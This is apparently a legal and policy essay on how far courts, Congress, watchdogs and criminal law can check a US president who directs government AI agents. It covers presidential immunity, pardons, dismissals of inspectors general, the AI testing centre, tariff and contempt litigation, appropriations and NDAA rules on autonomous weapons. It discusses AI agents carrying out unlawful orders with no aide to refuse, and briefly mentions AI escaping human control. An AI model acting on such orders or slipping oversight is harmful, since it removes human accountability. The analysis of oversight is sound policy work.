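Suppose a president orders an intelligence agency's AI agents to break into a rival candidate's email. Federal law makes hacking a crime but exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work. The president would say he suspected foreign interference, and a judge deciding whether the order was official couldn't consider whether that was his real motive. He would probably be presumptively immune from prosecution for the order. A prosecutor's best reply is that Congress has regulated surveillance inside the United States since 1978, so this power doesn't belong to the president alone. That is a strong argument, but to overcome the presumption the prosecutor must show that the charge poses no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority, and no court has yet decided what that takes.

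The president would face less legal risk if he gave the same job to the FBI and called it a criminal investigation. He could then claim absolute immunity, because the Court treated control over investigations as a core presidential power. His risk would depend more on which agency ran the agents than on what they did.

In the second case, a president tells the Justice Department to have a model search the records of a thousand critics for any offence and to prosecute whatever it finds. Immunity is clearest in this case, because directing prosecutions is a core power whatever the motive. Sotomayor warned that immunity could extend to a president who fabricated evidence and insisted that the department use it. The critics could still ask judges to dismiss the charges as retaliation, and juries could acquit them. But the president would not risk prosecution for trying, and with a model the search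 would take little staff time.

The third president is running for re-election and uses his campaign's own model, on servers the campaign rents, to break into his opponent's email. He has no immunity, because this is private conduct. He would probably still have none if the model instead sent voters false polling dates, though his lawyers would point out that the Court considers most of a president's public statements official. The evidence rule could still weaken the prosecution. For example, if the president had discussed the plan with his attorney general while directing a federal investigation of the same opponent, a judge might exclude that conversation.

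A president therefore takes a greater legal risk by using his own AI model than by using the government's. The rule also makes computer logs less useful in court. Logs of everything a president typed into a government AI system would be strong evidence of what he intended, but a court might treat them as private records of an official act and keep them from the jury.

### Subordinates, pardons and software

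The immunity covers only the president, so officials who carried out the hacking could still face prosecution under a later administration. After Watergate, Nixon's aides H. R. Haldeman and John Ehrlichman and his former attorney general, John Mitchell, went to prison.

Legal advice can protect subordinates. In 2010 Justice Department lawyers advised the Obama administration that the law against killing Americans abroad didn't prohibit a strike on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American in Yemen whom officials considered an al-Qaeda leader. They reasoned that the law covers only unlawful killings and that the officials would be acting with public authority. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office that writes such opinions needs reform to keep biased opinions from enabling harmful uses of AI.

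Pardons offer more complete protection. A president can pardon a federal crime as soon as someone has committed it, before any charge, and Congress can't limit the power. He can't pardon a crime in advance, but he can promise a pardon. In 1992 George H. W. Bush pardoned his former colleague Caspar Weinberger days before Weinberger's trial over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal. On his last day in office, Joe Biden pardoned relatives and officials who hadn't been charged, saying he feared political prosecutions. Hours later Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol. In November 2025 he pardoned Rudy Giuliani and dozens of others accused of helping him try to overturn the 2020 election.

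An official who has been promised a pardon still risks prosecution. A presidential pardon doesn't cover state crimes, and hacking is a crime in every state, though federal officials can claim some protection from state prosecution for acts done as part of their jobs. The president may also break his word or leave office unexpectedly. Haldeman asked for a pardon in the last days of Nixon's presidency, and Nixon refused.

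These risks give each person in the chain of command a reason to refuse an order, or to testify about it later. John Dean, Nixon's White House lawyer, pleaded guilty and became the main witness against the others in the Watergate cover-up. If the president typed the order directly into an AI agent that had access to an agency's hacking tools, there would be no aide like Dean to refuse or testify. Prosecutors can't charge software, and the engineers who set it up would have committed no crime unless they knew what it was for. The president might be the only person who had committed a crime, and he might be immune from prosecution.

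Congress could reduce this problem by requiring a named official to approve certain actions by AI agents and making that official criminally responsible. O'Keefe and colleagues ask when having a human in the loop really makes someone accountable. An official who approves ten thousand actions a day hasn't really decided on each one, and a president could pardon him. They also ask whether people should be able to sue the government for damages when it uses AI to violate their rights. A pardon wouldn't block such a lawsuit, but the victims would first have to find out what had happened.

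### Watchdogs a president can dismiss

Congress created inspectors general in 1978 to audit and investigate federal agencies from within and to report to both agency heads and Congress. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

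Presidents of both parties had removed inspectors general before. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed all those he inherited, later rehiring some, and Barack Obama removed one in 2009. Congress gradually required more notice and fuller explanations, but it never required a president to have a good reason. The inspector general for AI that Rozenshtein proposes would be as easy to dismiss as the existing ones.

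Federal employees who report wrongdoing can seek help from the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against whistleblowers, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals against dismissal. In February 2025 Trump removed the head of the office and a Democratic member of the board. In emergency orders, the Supreme Court repeatedly let him remove members of such bodies before it ruled on whether he had the power to do so (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

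Civil servants still have most of their legal protections, but in early 2026 the government's personnel office completed a rule that makes it easier to dismiss career staff in jobs that influence policy, about 50,000 by its estimate. The administration argues that elected leaders must be able to remove staff who obstruct their policies. But these staff are also among the most likely to see an unlawful order before anyone carries it out.

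The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews surveillance and other counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three to act. A judge ruled in favour of two of them that May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The staff can still write reports, as they did on Section 702, but no member can be confident of keeping the job after criticising a programme the president favours.

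### Who can fire whom

Most of these disputes concern whether Congress can protect an official from dismissal. In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled that Woodrow Wilson had been free to fire a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it made an exception for agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. The Court applied the exception again in 1958 but, according to Ballotpedia, narrowed it in 2020 and 2021 in cases about the heads of two agencies that regulate finance and housing. Biden relied on those rulings when he dismissed the head of Social Security in July 2021, although a statute protected him.

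Trump went further in March 2025 by firing the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law required a cause such as neglect or misconduct, but he instead told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that an agency enforcing some 80 statutes plainly exercises executive power. Roberts rejected Slaughter's proposal that judges ask only whether Congress's limits on the president were reasonable, writing that her theory would let Congress take over most of the Justice Department.

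The Court left open whether Congress can still protect officials outside the usual executive functions from removal, such as the judges of certain specialised courts. The Federal Reserve is the other main candidate for such protection. On the same day, the justices voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in office for the time being. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, this ruling was narrow and rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never upheld an order stopping a president from removing an executive officer.

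*Slaughter* gives a president more influence over AI companies as well as officials. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees Anthropic's sale of shares. A president can now dismiss commissioners who refuse to start or drop such an investigation. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) describes the effect on agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products, which Congress created expecting them to have some independence from the White House.

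### The AI testing centre

The federal centre that tests AI models never had that kind of legal protection. The Biden administration set it up inside the Commerce Department, where leading companies voluntarily shared details of their models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

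*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. His predecessor lost the job within days of getting it in April. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

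Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Better coordination is a reasonable aim, and the centre's staff always worked for a department whose secretary answers to the president. The more serious loss is the published reports, because without them the White House can learn what the most powerful models do while Congress and the public see only what the companies choose to release.

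On 14 September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He was answering calls for more government oversight from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and from Elon Musk, after a series of hacks by AI agents, and he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He was talking about AI that escapes human control, and a decisive president might well help with that, but a president can't be the guardrail against their own misuse of AI.

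### The case for presidential control

The best defence of these changes is the majority's argument in *Slaughter* that officials answer to voters through the president, an idea Roberts traced to James Madison. Under the old rules, a voter who disliked an FTC decision couldn't remove the commissioners, who served seven-year terms, and the president could truthfully say he couldn't either. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies were ever independent, and thought they often just became more obedient to Congress.

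This argument applies to AI too. If CAISI approved a model that went on to cause a disaster, voters would know whom to blame. A board of experts with protected jobs might be too close to the industry it tested, and voters could not remove it.

But voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about, and several of the officials Trump dismissed had the job of investigating the executive branch. In *Slaughter*, Roberts also relied on Alexander Hamilton's argument that a single president leaves no doubt about who deserves "the blame or the punishment" for a bad decision, although two years earlier he had written the presidential immunity opinion, which removed much of the threat of criminal punishment.

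Putting expert watchdogs under Congress could preserve them without limiting the president's control of the executive branch. In *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, Bhagwat and Brownstein (2025) propose expert agencies that would advise Congress and draft bipartisan bills for quick votes. An AI testing body could be set up the same way. It couldn't enforce any law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. But it could test AI models and publish the results, much as GAO, Congress's audit office, already examines federal agencies. It would need the labs' cooperation, or a congressional subpoena if they refused.

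## Courts as a check

Federal judges serve for life, and a president can't dismiss them or cut their pay. Judges have used that independence to block the second Trump administration in hundreds of lawsuits, which is the best evidence against the claim that a president with AI could escape control. The administration's biggest defeat came in February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs.

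### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to put tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every country. The act lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency, but it doesn't mention tariffs. Small businesses and a group of states sued. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed voted against him.

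Chief Justice Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to set tariffs in peacetime, so its case rested on those two words. Many laws let officials regulate something, but the government couldn't name one where that included the power to tax. If "regulate" covered taxes, the act would also let a president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. In almost fifty years, no other president had used the act to impose a tariff.

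Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for vast powers. They wrote that it has no exception for emergencies. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the act was enough. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine looks more tenuous as a result. This matters to any AI lab that hopes to use the doctrine to challenge a Defense Production Act order.

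The administration obeyed the ruling but sought another legal basis for tariffs. On the day of the ruling, it imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for up to 150 days without congressional approval. It stopped collecting the tariffs that the Court had struck down on 24 February. Justice Kavanaugh had suggested in his dissent that other laws might justify most of the same tariffs, according to *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (Howe, 2026). A trade court ordered the government to refund about $165 billion to more than 330,000 importers, according to *Tariff Refund Mechanism Takes Shape After Supreme Court’s IEEPA Ruling* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026).

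A president gave up a policy he cared about a great deal because judges told him to, but by then the government had collected the tariffs for a year. A court first ruled against them in May 2025, and higher courts let collection continue for almost nine months while they considered the case. The justices also had an unusually easy kind of question, about the meaning of two words, and did not have to decide whether the emergency was real.

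### Deference when a president claims a threat

Judges are much less confident about facts that only the government knows. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had defied a military order excluding Japanese Americans from part of California. The majority accepted the army's account of the danger. Decades later, researchers discovered that government lawyers had withheld from the justices intelligence reports that contradicted that account.

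In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on most travel from several mainly Muslim countries, by five votes to four. During his campaign, Trump had called for a ban on Muslims entering the country, but the majority asked little more than whether the policy had a plausible security justification. The lawsuits still changed the policy, because the administration narrowed it and reviewed each country's vetting after lower courts blocked two earlier versions.

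The main exceptions concern imprisonment. Yaser Hamdi, an American captured in Afghanistan in 2001, spent more than two years in military custody without charge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court ruled that he must have a fair chance to dispute the accusations before a neutral decision-maker, and Justice O'Connor wrote that a state of war "is not a blank check for the President". In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court let foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay, some for six years, challenge their detention in federal court, although Congress had tried to prevent this. Rozenshtein counts both cases, along with the steel seizure ruling, as exceptions to a pattern of deference.

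Judges also routinely defer to the executive through the presumption of regularity. They assume that officials did their jobs properly and acted for the reasons they gave, unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025) lists 90 cases since January 2025 in which judges distrusted what the government told them. A judge in New Jersey wrote in February 2026 that the presumption had been "undeniably eroded". McSwane, Rebala and Astudillo's *Federal Judges Chastise Trump’s Justice Department for “Unlawful,” “Unethical” and “Unseemly” Conduct* (2026) found the same frustration among judges nominated by presidents of both parties. According to Goodman and Morganstein-Foley's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* (2026), the Supreme Court affirmed in *Trump v. Cook*, the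 Federal Reserve case, that judges may examine whether a president's stated reason is a pretext.

Sceptical judges would be a safeguard if the government had to vouch for a secret AI system, but judges are not consistently sceptical. In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's account of the risk from Anthropic, a month after a trial judge had rejected most of it.

### Who can sue, and how long it takes

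Judges can't start a case. Someone has to sue and show "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The importers could easily do this because they had paid the tariffs.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and it usually lasts about two weeks. A preliminary injunction takes longer to obtain but can last until the end of the case. The government can ask a higher court to suspend an injunction. The Supreme Court handles such requests on its emergency docket, often within weeks and with little explanation.

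Until 2025 a single trial judge could block a policy for the whole country, and judges did this to presidents of both parties. The Biden administration had also asked the Supreme Court to limit the practice. In *Trump v. CASA* (27 June 2025), a case about Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Court ruled six to three that these universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave judges. A judge may now generally protect only the people who sued. The majority argued that one district judge shouldn't set national policy, and that universal injunctions let challengers file in many courts and need to win only once.

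Broad relief is still possible. People in the same position can sue as a class, and a state can ask for whatever relief it needs to be fully protected. The Court didn't decide whether judges can still set aside an agency's rule altogether. Within two weeks of the decision, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order again on behalf of a nationwide class of babies. But class actions have extra requirements, and relief limited to the plaintiffs leaves most people unprotected. When the trade court found the Section 122 tariffs unlawful in May 2026, its relief covered only the plaintiffs with standing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US Tariff Update* (2026).

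### When officials ignore an order

When officials ignore a judge's order, the judge can demand an explanation, question them under oath, and hold them in contempt. Civil contempt means fines or jail until the person complies. Criminal contempt punishes past defiance, but a president can pardon it, as Trump did in 2017 for Joe Arpaio, a former Arizona sheriff. The marshals who would carry out an arrest work for the Justice Department.

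The longest test began on 15 March 2025, when Chief Judge James Boasberg barred the administration from sending groups of Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador under an eighteenth-century law and told it to turn the planes around. Two planeloads went anyway, and El Salvador held the men in a prison for months. Boasberg opened a contempt inquiry, but in April 2026 a divided appeals panel told him to end it. The Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026) reports that the full D.C. Circuit seemed inclined to let him continue when it heard the case on 29 September, more than eighteen months after his order. The government maintains that it complied when the order is read correctly.

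Smaller cases have ended faster. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to appear in person because the agency had failed to release a detainee. ICE released the man, and Schiltz cancelled the hearing. He attached a list of at least 96 orders that officials had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In September a judge whom Trump had appointed held the administration in contempt for deporting a 19-year-old asylum seeker a second time, in violation of three court orders, according to Politico reporting cited in Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt for defying 3 court* (2026).

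### Counting wins, losses and defiance

Several organisations have counted these rulings, using different definitions. An Associated Press review of court records, described in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026), counted only lawsuits in which a trial judge ruled that the administration was violating an order. Just Security also includes cases in which judges only voiced concern. It separately counts the many habeas petitions in which detained immigrants ask a judge to rule on whether their detention is lawful. A Washington Post analysis, summarised in The Independent's *What order?*, used the loosest definition, including accusations of slow responses and misrepresented facts. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* counted the Supreme Court's interim orders.

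| Count | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanawala | January 2025 to April 2026 | Lawsuits with a ruling of non-compliance | 31, about one in eight of those in which judges had blocked the administration |
| Just Security | January 2025 to March 2026 | Cases raising concern about non-compliance, without habeas | 34 |
| Just Security | To June 2026 | Habeas cases with non-compliance | At least 740 |
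| The Independent | To July 2025 | Accusations of resisting orders | About 34 per cent of 165 |
| Bloomberg Law | January 2025 to January 2026 | Supreme Court emergency orders | 21 of 27 for the administration |

The Associated Press figure implies that judges had at least temporarily blocked the administration in roughly 250 of more than 700 lawsuits. Scholars and former judges told Thanawala they could recall at most a few violations during any other recent full presidential term, including Trump's first. Republican presidents had appointed 7 of the judges who found violations, and Democratic presidents had appointed 22.

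The administration's defenders point to later rulings by higher courts, which in 15 of the 31 lawsuits allowed the underlying policy, limited what the trial judge could do about the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, says officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". Those rulings are a fair answer to the claim that the trial judges were right about the law, but they don't excuse disobeying an order before a higher court has suspended it. In about a third of the lawsuits, officials eventually backed down.

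The emergency docket figures also need care because the government chooses which defeats to bring to the Supreme Court, presumably those it expects to reverse. Bloomberg Law left out cases in which the justices postponed a decision, such as Lisa Cook's, where the delay kept her in office. Interim orders also aren't final rulings, and the administration later lost on tariffs. Still, the Court has been more receptive to Trump than it was to Biden. SCOTUSblog reports that it granted 31 per cent of substantive emergency applications during Biden's presidency and 67 per cent so far in Trump's second term.

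The habeas count is a minimum. Lawfare notes that nobody keeps a coordinated public record of non-compliance in these cases, and that some violations in New Jersey became known only because the government admitted them.

### Speed and scale

Even without AI, officials have acted before judges could stop them, as the flights to El Salvador illustrate. O'Keefe and colleagues predict that AI agents would make this common. The harm depends on whether a court can undo the action. For example, the government can refund a tariff, but officials who have read a rival's email will still know his strategy.

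The closest real test of courts as a check on a mass action by computer came in spring 2025. ICE ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a crime database and terminated the student records of thousands who matched, some over traffic offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped. Students filed more than a hundred lawsuits, and judges in dozens of them ordered ICE to reverse the terminations. By late April, a few weeks after the terminations began, the government was restoring the records, including those of students who hadn't sued. Judges acted quickly enough in that case, though some students had already left the country.

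An order against every visa overstay would be about a hundred times larger. Congress has authorised fewer than 700 federal trial judges, so if everyone on the 2024 list sued separately, each judge would receive about 700 extra cases. A class action would avoid this, but only if the group's circumstances were similar enough, which might be harder to show if the government used AI to write a different reason for each person.

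### Harms no one can trace, systems no one can inspect

To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must trace the injury to the defendant. People who suspected the National Security Agency of spying on them have already lost cases because they could not do this. AI could extend the problem to anonymous hacking, propaganda and decisions about whom to investigate. This is a forecast, but it assumes only that judges will keep applying current rules.

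Rozenshtein also argues that judges have no framework for reviewing an algorithm's military judgments. They have coped better in civilian cases. In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled against the state over a formula that had cut disabled people's care budgets, because the formula was unreliable and the state gave them no fair way to challenge it. In 2017 a judge in Houston let teachers pursue a claim that the school district was using secret software to rate them, and the district settled. Neither judge needed to understand the software in detail. An agency risks losing if it can't explain a decision, and Just Security lists 91 cases since January 2025 in which judges found the government's action "arbitrary and capricious". This protection is weakest in national security cases, where the state secrets privilege can keep the system out of court.

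A well-built system might be harder to challenge than a careless one. Rozenshtein suggests that perfectly consistent enforcement could satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that software more accurate than officials could satisfy due process. A judge would then have little reason to stop a harsh policy that Congress had authorised.

AI could also help the courts by finding everyone a policy had harmed, drafting their claims and summarising a million pages of government records for a judge. Lawyers already use it for some of this work, with mixed results. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff had used AI to draft them. Today's models are better, but much of the delay has other causes. Drafting tools wouldn't have shortened the nine months in which higher courts let the government collect tariffs, or made the government turn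 the deportation planes around.

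## Congress: money, oversight and impeachment

Judges have to wait for somebody to sue, but Congress can act against a president on its own initiative. It can refuse him money, demand information from his officials and remove him from office.

### How appropriations bind a president

The Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides money for a purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), a draft bill from November, would provide about $56 billion for soldiers' pay, clothing and travel. The Army couldn't spend that money on computers, except through the limited transfers Congress allows. An official who commits more money than Congress has provided can go to prison under the Antideficiency Act, though prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone.

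Many appropriations are much looser. Civilian agencies often receive a single sum for "salaries and expenses", and in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review how an agency divides a lump sum. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, describes how appropriations law allows very broad grants of power to the executive and often leaves judges no role.

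Presidents of both parties have tested these limits. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency to take $3.6 billion from military construction for a border wall. Congress voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed the resolution. Biden tried to cancel about $430 billion in student debt under a 2003 law, but the Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2023.

### Refusing to spend

A president can also defy Congress by refusing to spend money it has appropriated, which is called impoundment. The practice goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who held back $50,000 for gunboats he no longer needed. Richard Nixon impounded billions to kill programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel spending must now ask Congress, and may withhold the money for 45 days while it decides. If Congress doesn't agree, he has to release the money. Trump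 used this procedure in July 2025, when Congress cancelled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

A "pocket rescission" is a request sent so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Trump used one in 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. Humanitarian groups sued, and a federal judge ordered the government to spend the money, finding that the government's argument had "no support in the text" of the act. That September the Supreme Court let the government keep withholding the money. The justices thought the groups probably couldn't sue, and they didn't decide whether the tactic was legal (Executive Watch, 2026, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*).

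On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, the administration again moved to cancel spending that Congress had approved. CBPP's *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* puts the sum at roughly $800 million from 11 accounts. CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026) puts it at almost $1 billion and reports that some lawmakers in both parties consider the tactic illegal. GAO concluded within days that a president may not let money expire in this way. The administration claims that the 1974 act allows it to hold the money for the full 45 days, however late in the fiscal year. It had also told the Supreme Court that the act set up a dialogue between the branches, with no place for private lawsuits. CBPP, a think tank that opposes the cancellations, replies that little dialogue is possible because the House has already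 left Washington.

A new lawsuit is under way. If private groups can't sue, enforcement would fall mostly to GAO, which the act allows to sue. GAO did so once in the act's first fifty years, in 1975, and dropped the case after the administration released the money.

These two cancellations were each less than a thousandth of federal spending, and the tactic works only on unspent money that is about to expire. It could help a president cut funding for the people who check AI, though it wouldn't help him buy AI. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that coordinates inspectors general, whose websites went offline until Republican senators objected and the office released some of the funds. The federal centre that tests AI models is so small that cancelling its whole budget would hardly change total federal spending.

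### Money that lasts for years

Congress has the most control over an agency that must ask for new funding every year. The Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time, because the drafters feared a permanent army under a king. Government lawyers have long read this limit as not covering weapons.

Other money can last much longer. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion, available until September 2029. The agency's ordinary budget is around $10 billion a year. A later Congress can take the money back only by passing another law, which Trump could veto.

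A government shutdown, in which Congress provides no money at all, should be its strongest form of pressure on the administration. But during the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025, the administration paid immigration officers with money from the July law and took about $8 billion from military research to pay the troops.

For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $1.15 trillion in ordinary defence spending. According to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats, it also wanted $67 billion for the war with Iran and $350 billion through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes the defence budget, preferred yearly funding. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns against relying on "one-time infusions of cash alone". The warning was about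 munitions and shipbuilding, but annual funding would also preserve the committee's own control.

### Would cheap AI labour weaken the power of the purse?

An agency that wants to do much more normally needs more people, and Congress can limit its plans by refusing to pay the new staff. In 2022 a Democratic Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service about $80 billion over ten years, much of it for enforcement. Republicans objected to the hiring of so many new auditors, and Congress later limited the expansion by taking back roughly half of the money.

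If AI agents could examine tax returns for the price of the computing, the IRS could expand its audits even if Congress refused to fund more staff. AI companies aim to build agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. A president with such agents would have much less reason to ask Congress for staff. The change would come sooner in civilian agencies, where a single account pays for both salaries and software, than in the armed forces, where savings on soldiers' pay can't simply be moved to computing.

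Computing and contracts need appropriations too, which gives Congress leverage over very large AI projects. Difficult work by the best models is expensive, and agencies generally can't accept free labour. Congress has less leverage over small projects. Reading every American's messages with a small model, for example, might cost about $36 million a year, which a department could find within its existing budget. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1. Those were introductory prices, but a committee has little leverage over a purchase that small.

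The price of an activity matters less when Congress bans all spending on it. Since 2014 Congress has forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on interfering with state medical marijuana laws, and in 2016 a federal appeals court let defendants use that ban to stop their prosecutions. A ban on spending "any funds" to score Americans' political views would apply equally whether the scoring cost a billion dollars or a hundred. Officials can still evade such bans. In the 1980s Congress cut off money for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and Ronald Reagan's aides funded them with the profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

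Congress would still have the power of the purse, but agencies could adopt cheap AI without making a budget request, which is often how Congress finds out about a programme, and members can't ban a system they don't know about. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve each government AI system for a particular function before an agency may use it. Agencies would then have to go to Congress again, but reviewing their requests would be a great deal of work for committees with few technical staff.

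### What Congress can find out

Committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Subpoenas are hard to enforce against the executive. Congress can refer a defiant official for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Under Biden it prosecuted two of Trump's former advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, who both went to prison. It declined to prosecute Biden's attorney general, Merrick Garland, after the Republican House held him in contempt in June 2024 for withholding a recording of Biden. A committee can sue instead, but that can take years. The House subpoenaed Trump's former White House lawyer Don McGahn in 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office.

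O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with congressional subpoenas automatically, or send updates to a committee in real time. They also suggest an AI auditor that could inspect secret systems and report on them without revealing the secrets. Congress would have to write such requirements into law, because presidents have little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

Secret programmes are even harder for Congress to oversee. The intelligence committees receive classified briefings, but a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping in such a briefing in 2003. He sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying he couldn't evaluate the programme because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer, and he kept a sealed copy. Members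 of Congress can reveal secrets in a speech or hearing without risking prosecution, as Senator Mike Gravel did with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, but they rarely do.

Congress has been adding reporting duties on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly law that sets defence policy and leaves the money to the appropriations bills. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace how these duties built up around the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The act for 2026 requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives its usual review of such a weapon. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration,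 but the Pentagon doesn't have to notify Congress again if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but counts a system as major only if at least 500 people use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users. Those systems matter most for the risk of a coup. A separate committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon will govern far more advanced AI. At the end of June there was no public sign that the committee had been set up, although the law doesn't require an announcement.

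According to Lawfare, the act also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of its AI systems. Members of Congress who ask for these records should learn which tools exist and how well they work, but they would learn less about whom the agencies use them on.

### AI limits in the defence bills

The 2026 act contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. The main ones call for reports, frameworks and committees, and none of those limits surveillance of Americans. Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws just before passing the act.

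Lawmakers became more ambitious after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would put detailed rules on autonomous weapons into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise such weapons and shut them down, and the weapons would have to record how they chose targets (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of the text came from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who aimed to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

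Those rules deal with one of the two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop. The draft is less specific than rival Democratic bills on the other limit, domestic surveillance. It also relies on a Pentagon office for testing, though the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

On 5 June, five days before the Senate committee finished, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days. The House version of the bill would give the Pentagon a year and let it decide most of the content, though the bill calls for rules that identify the human commander responsible for each use of force. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

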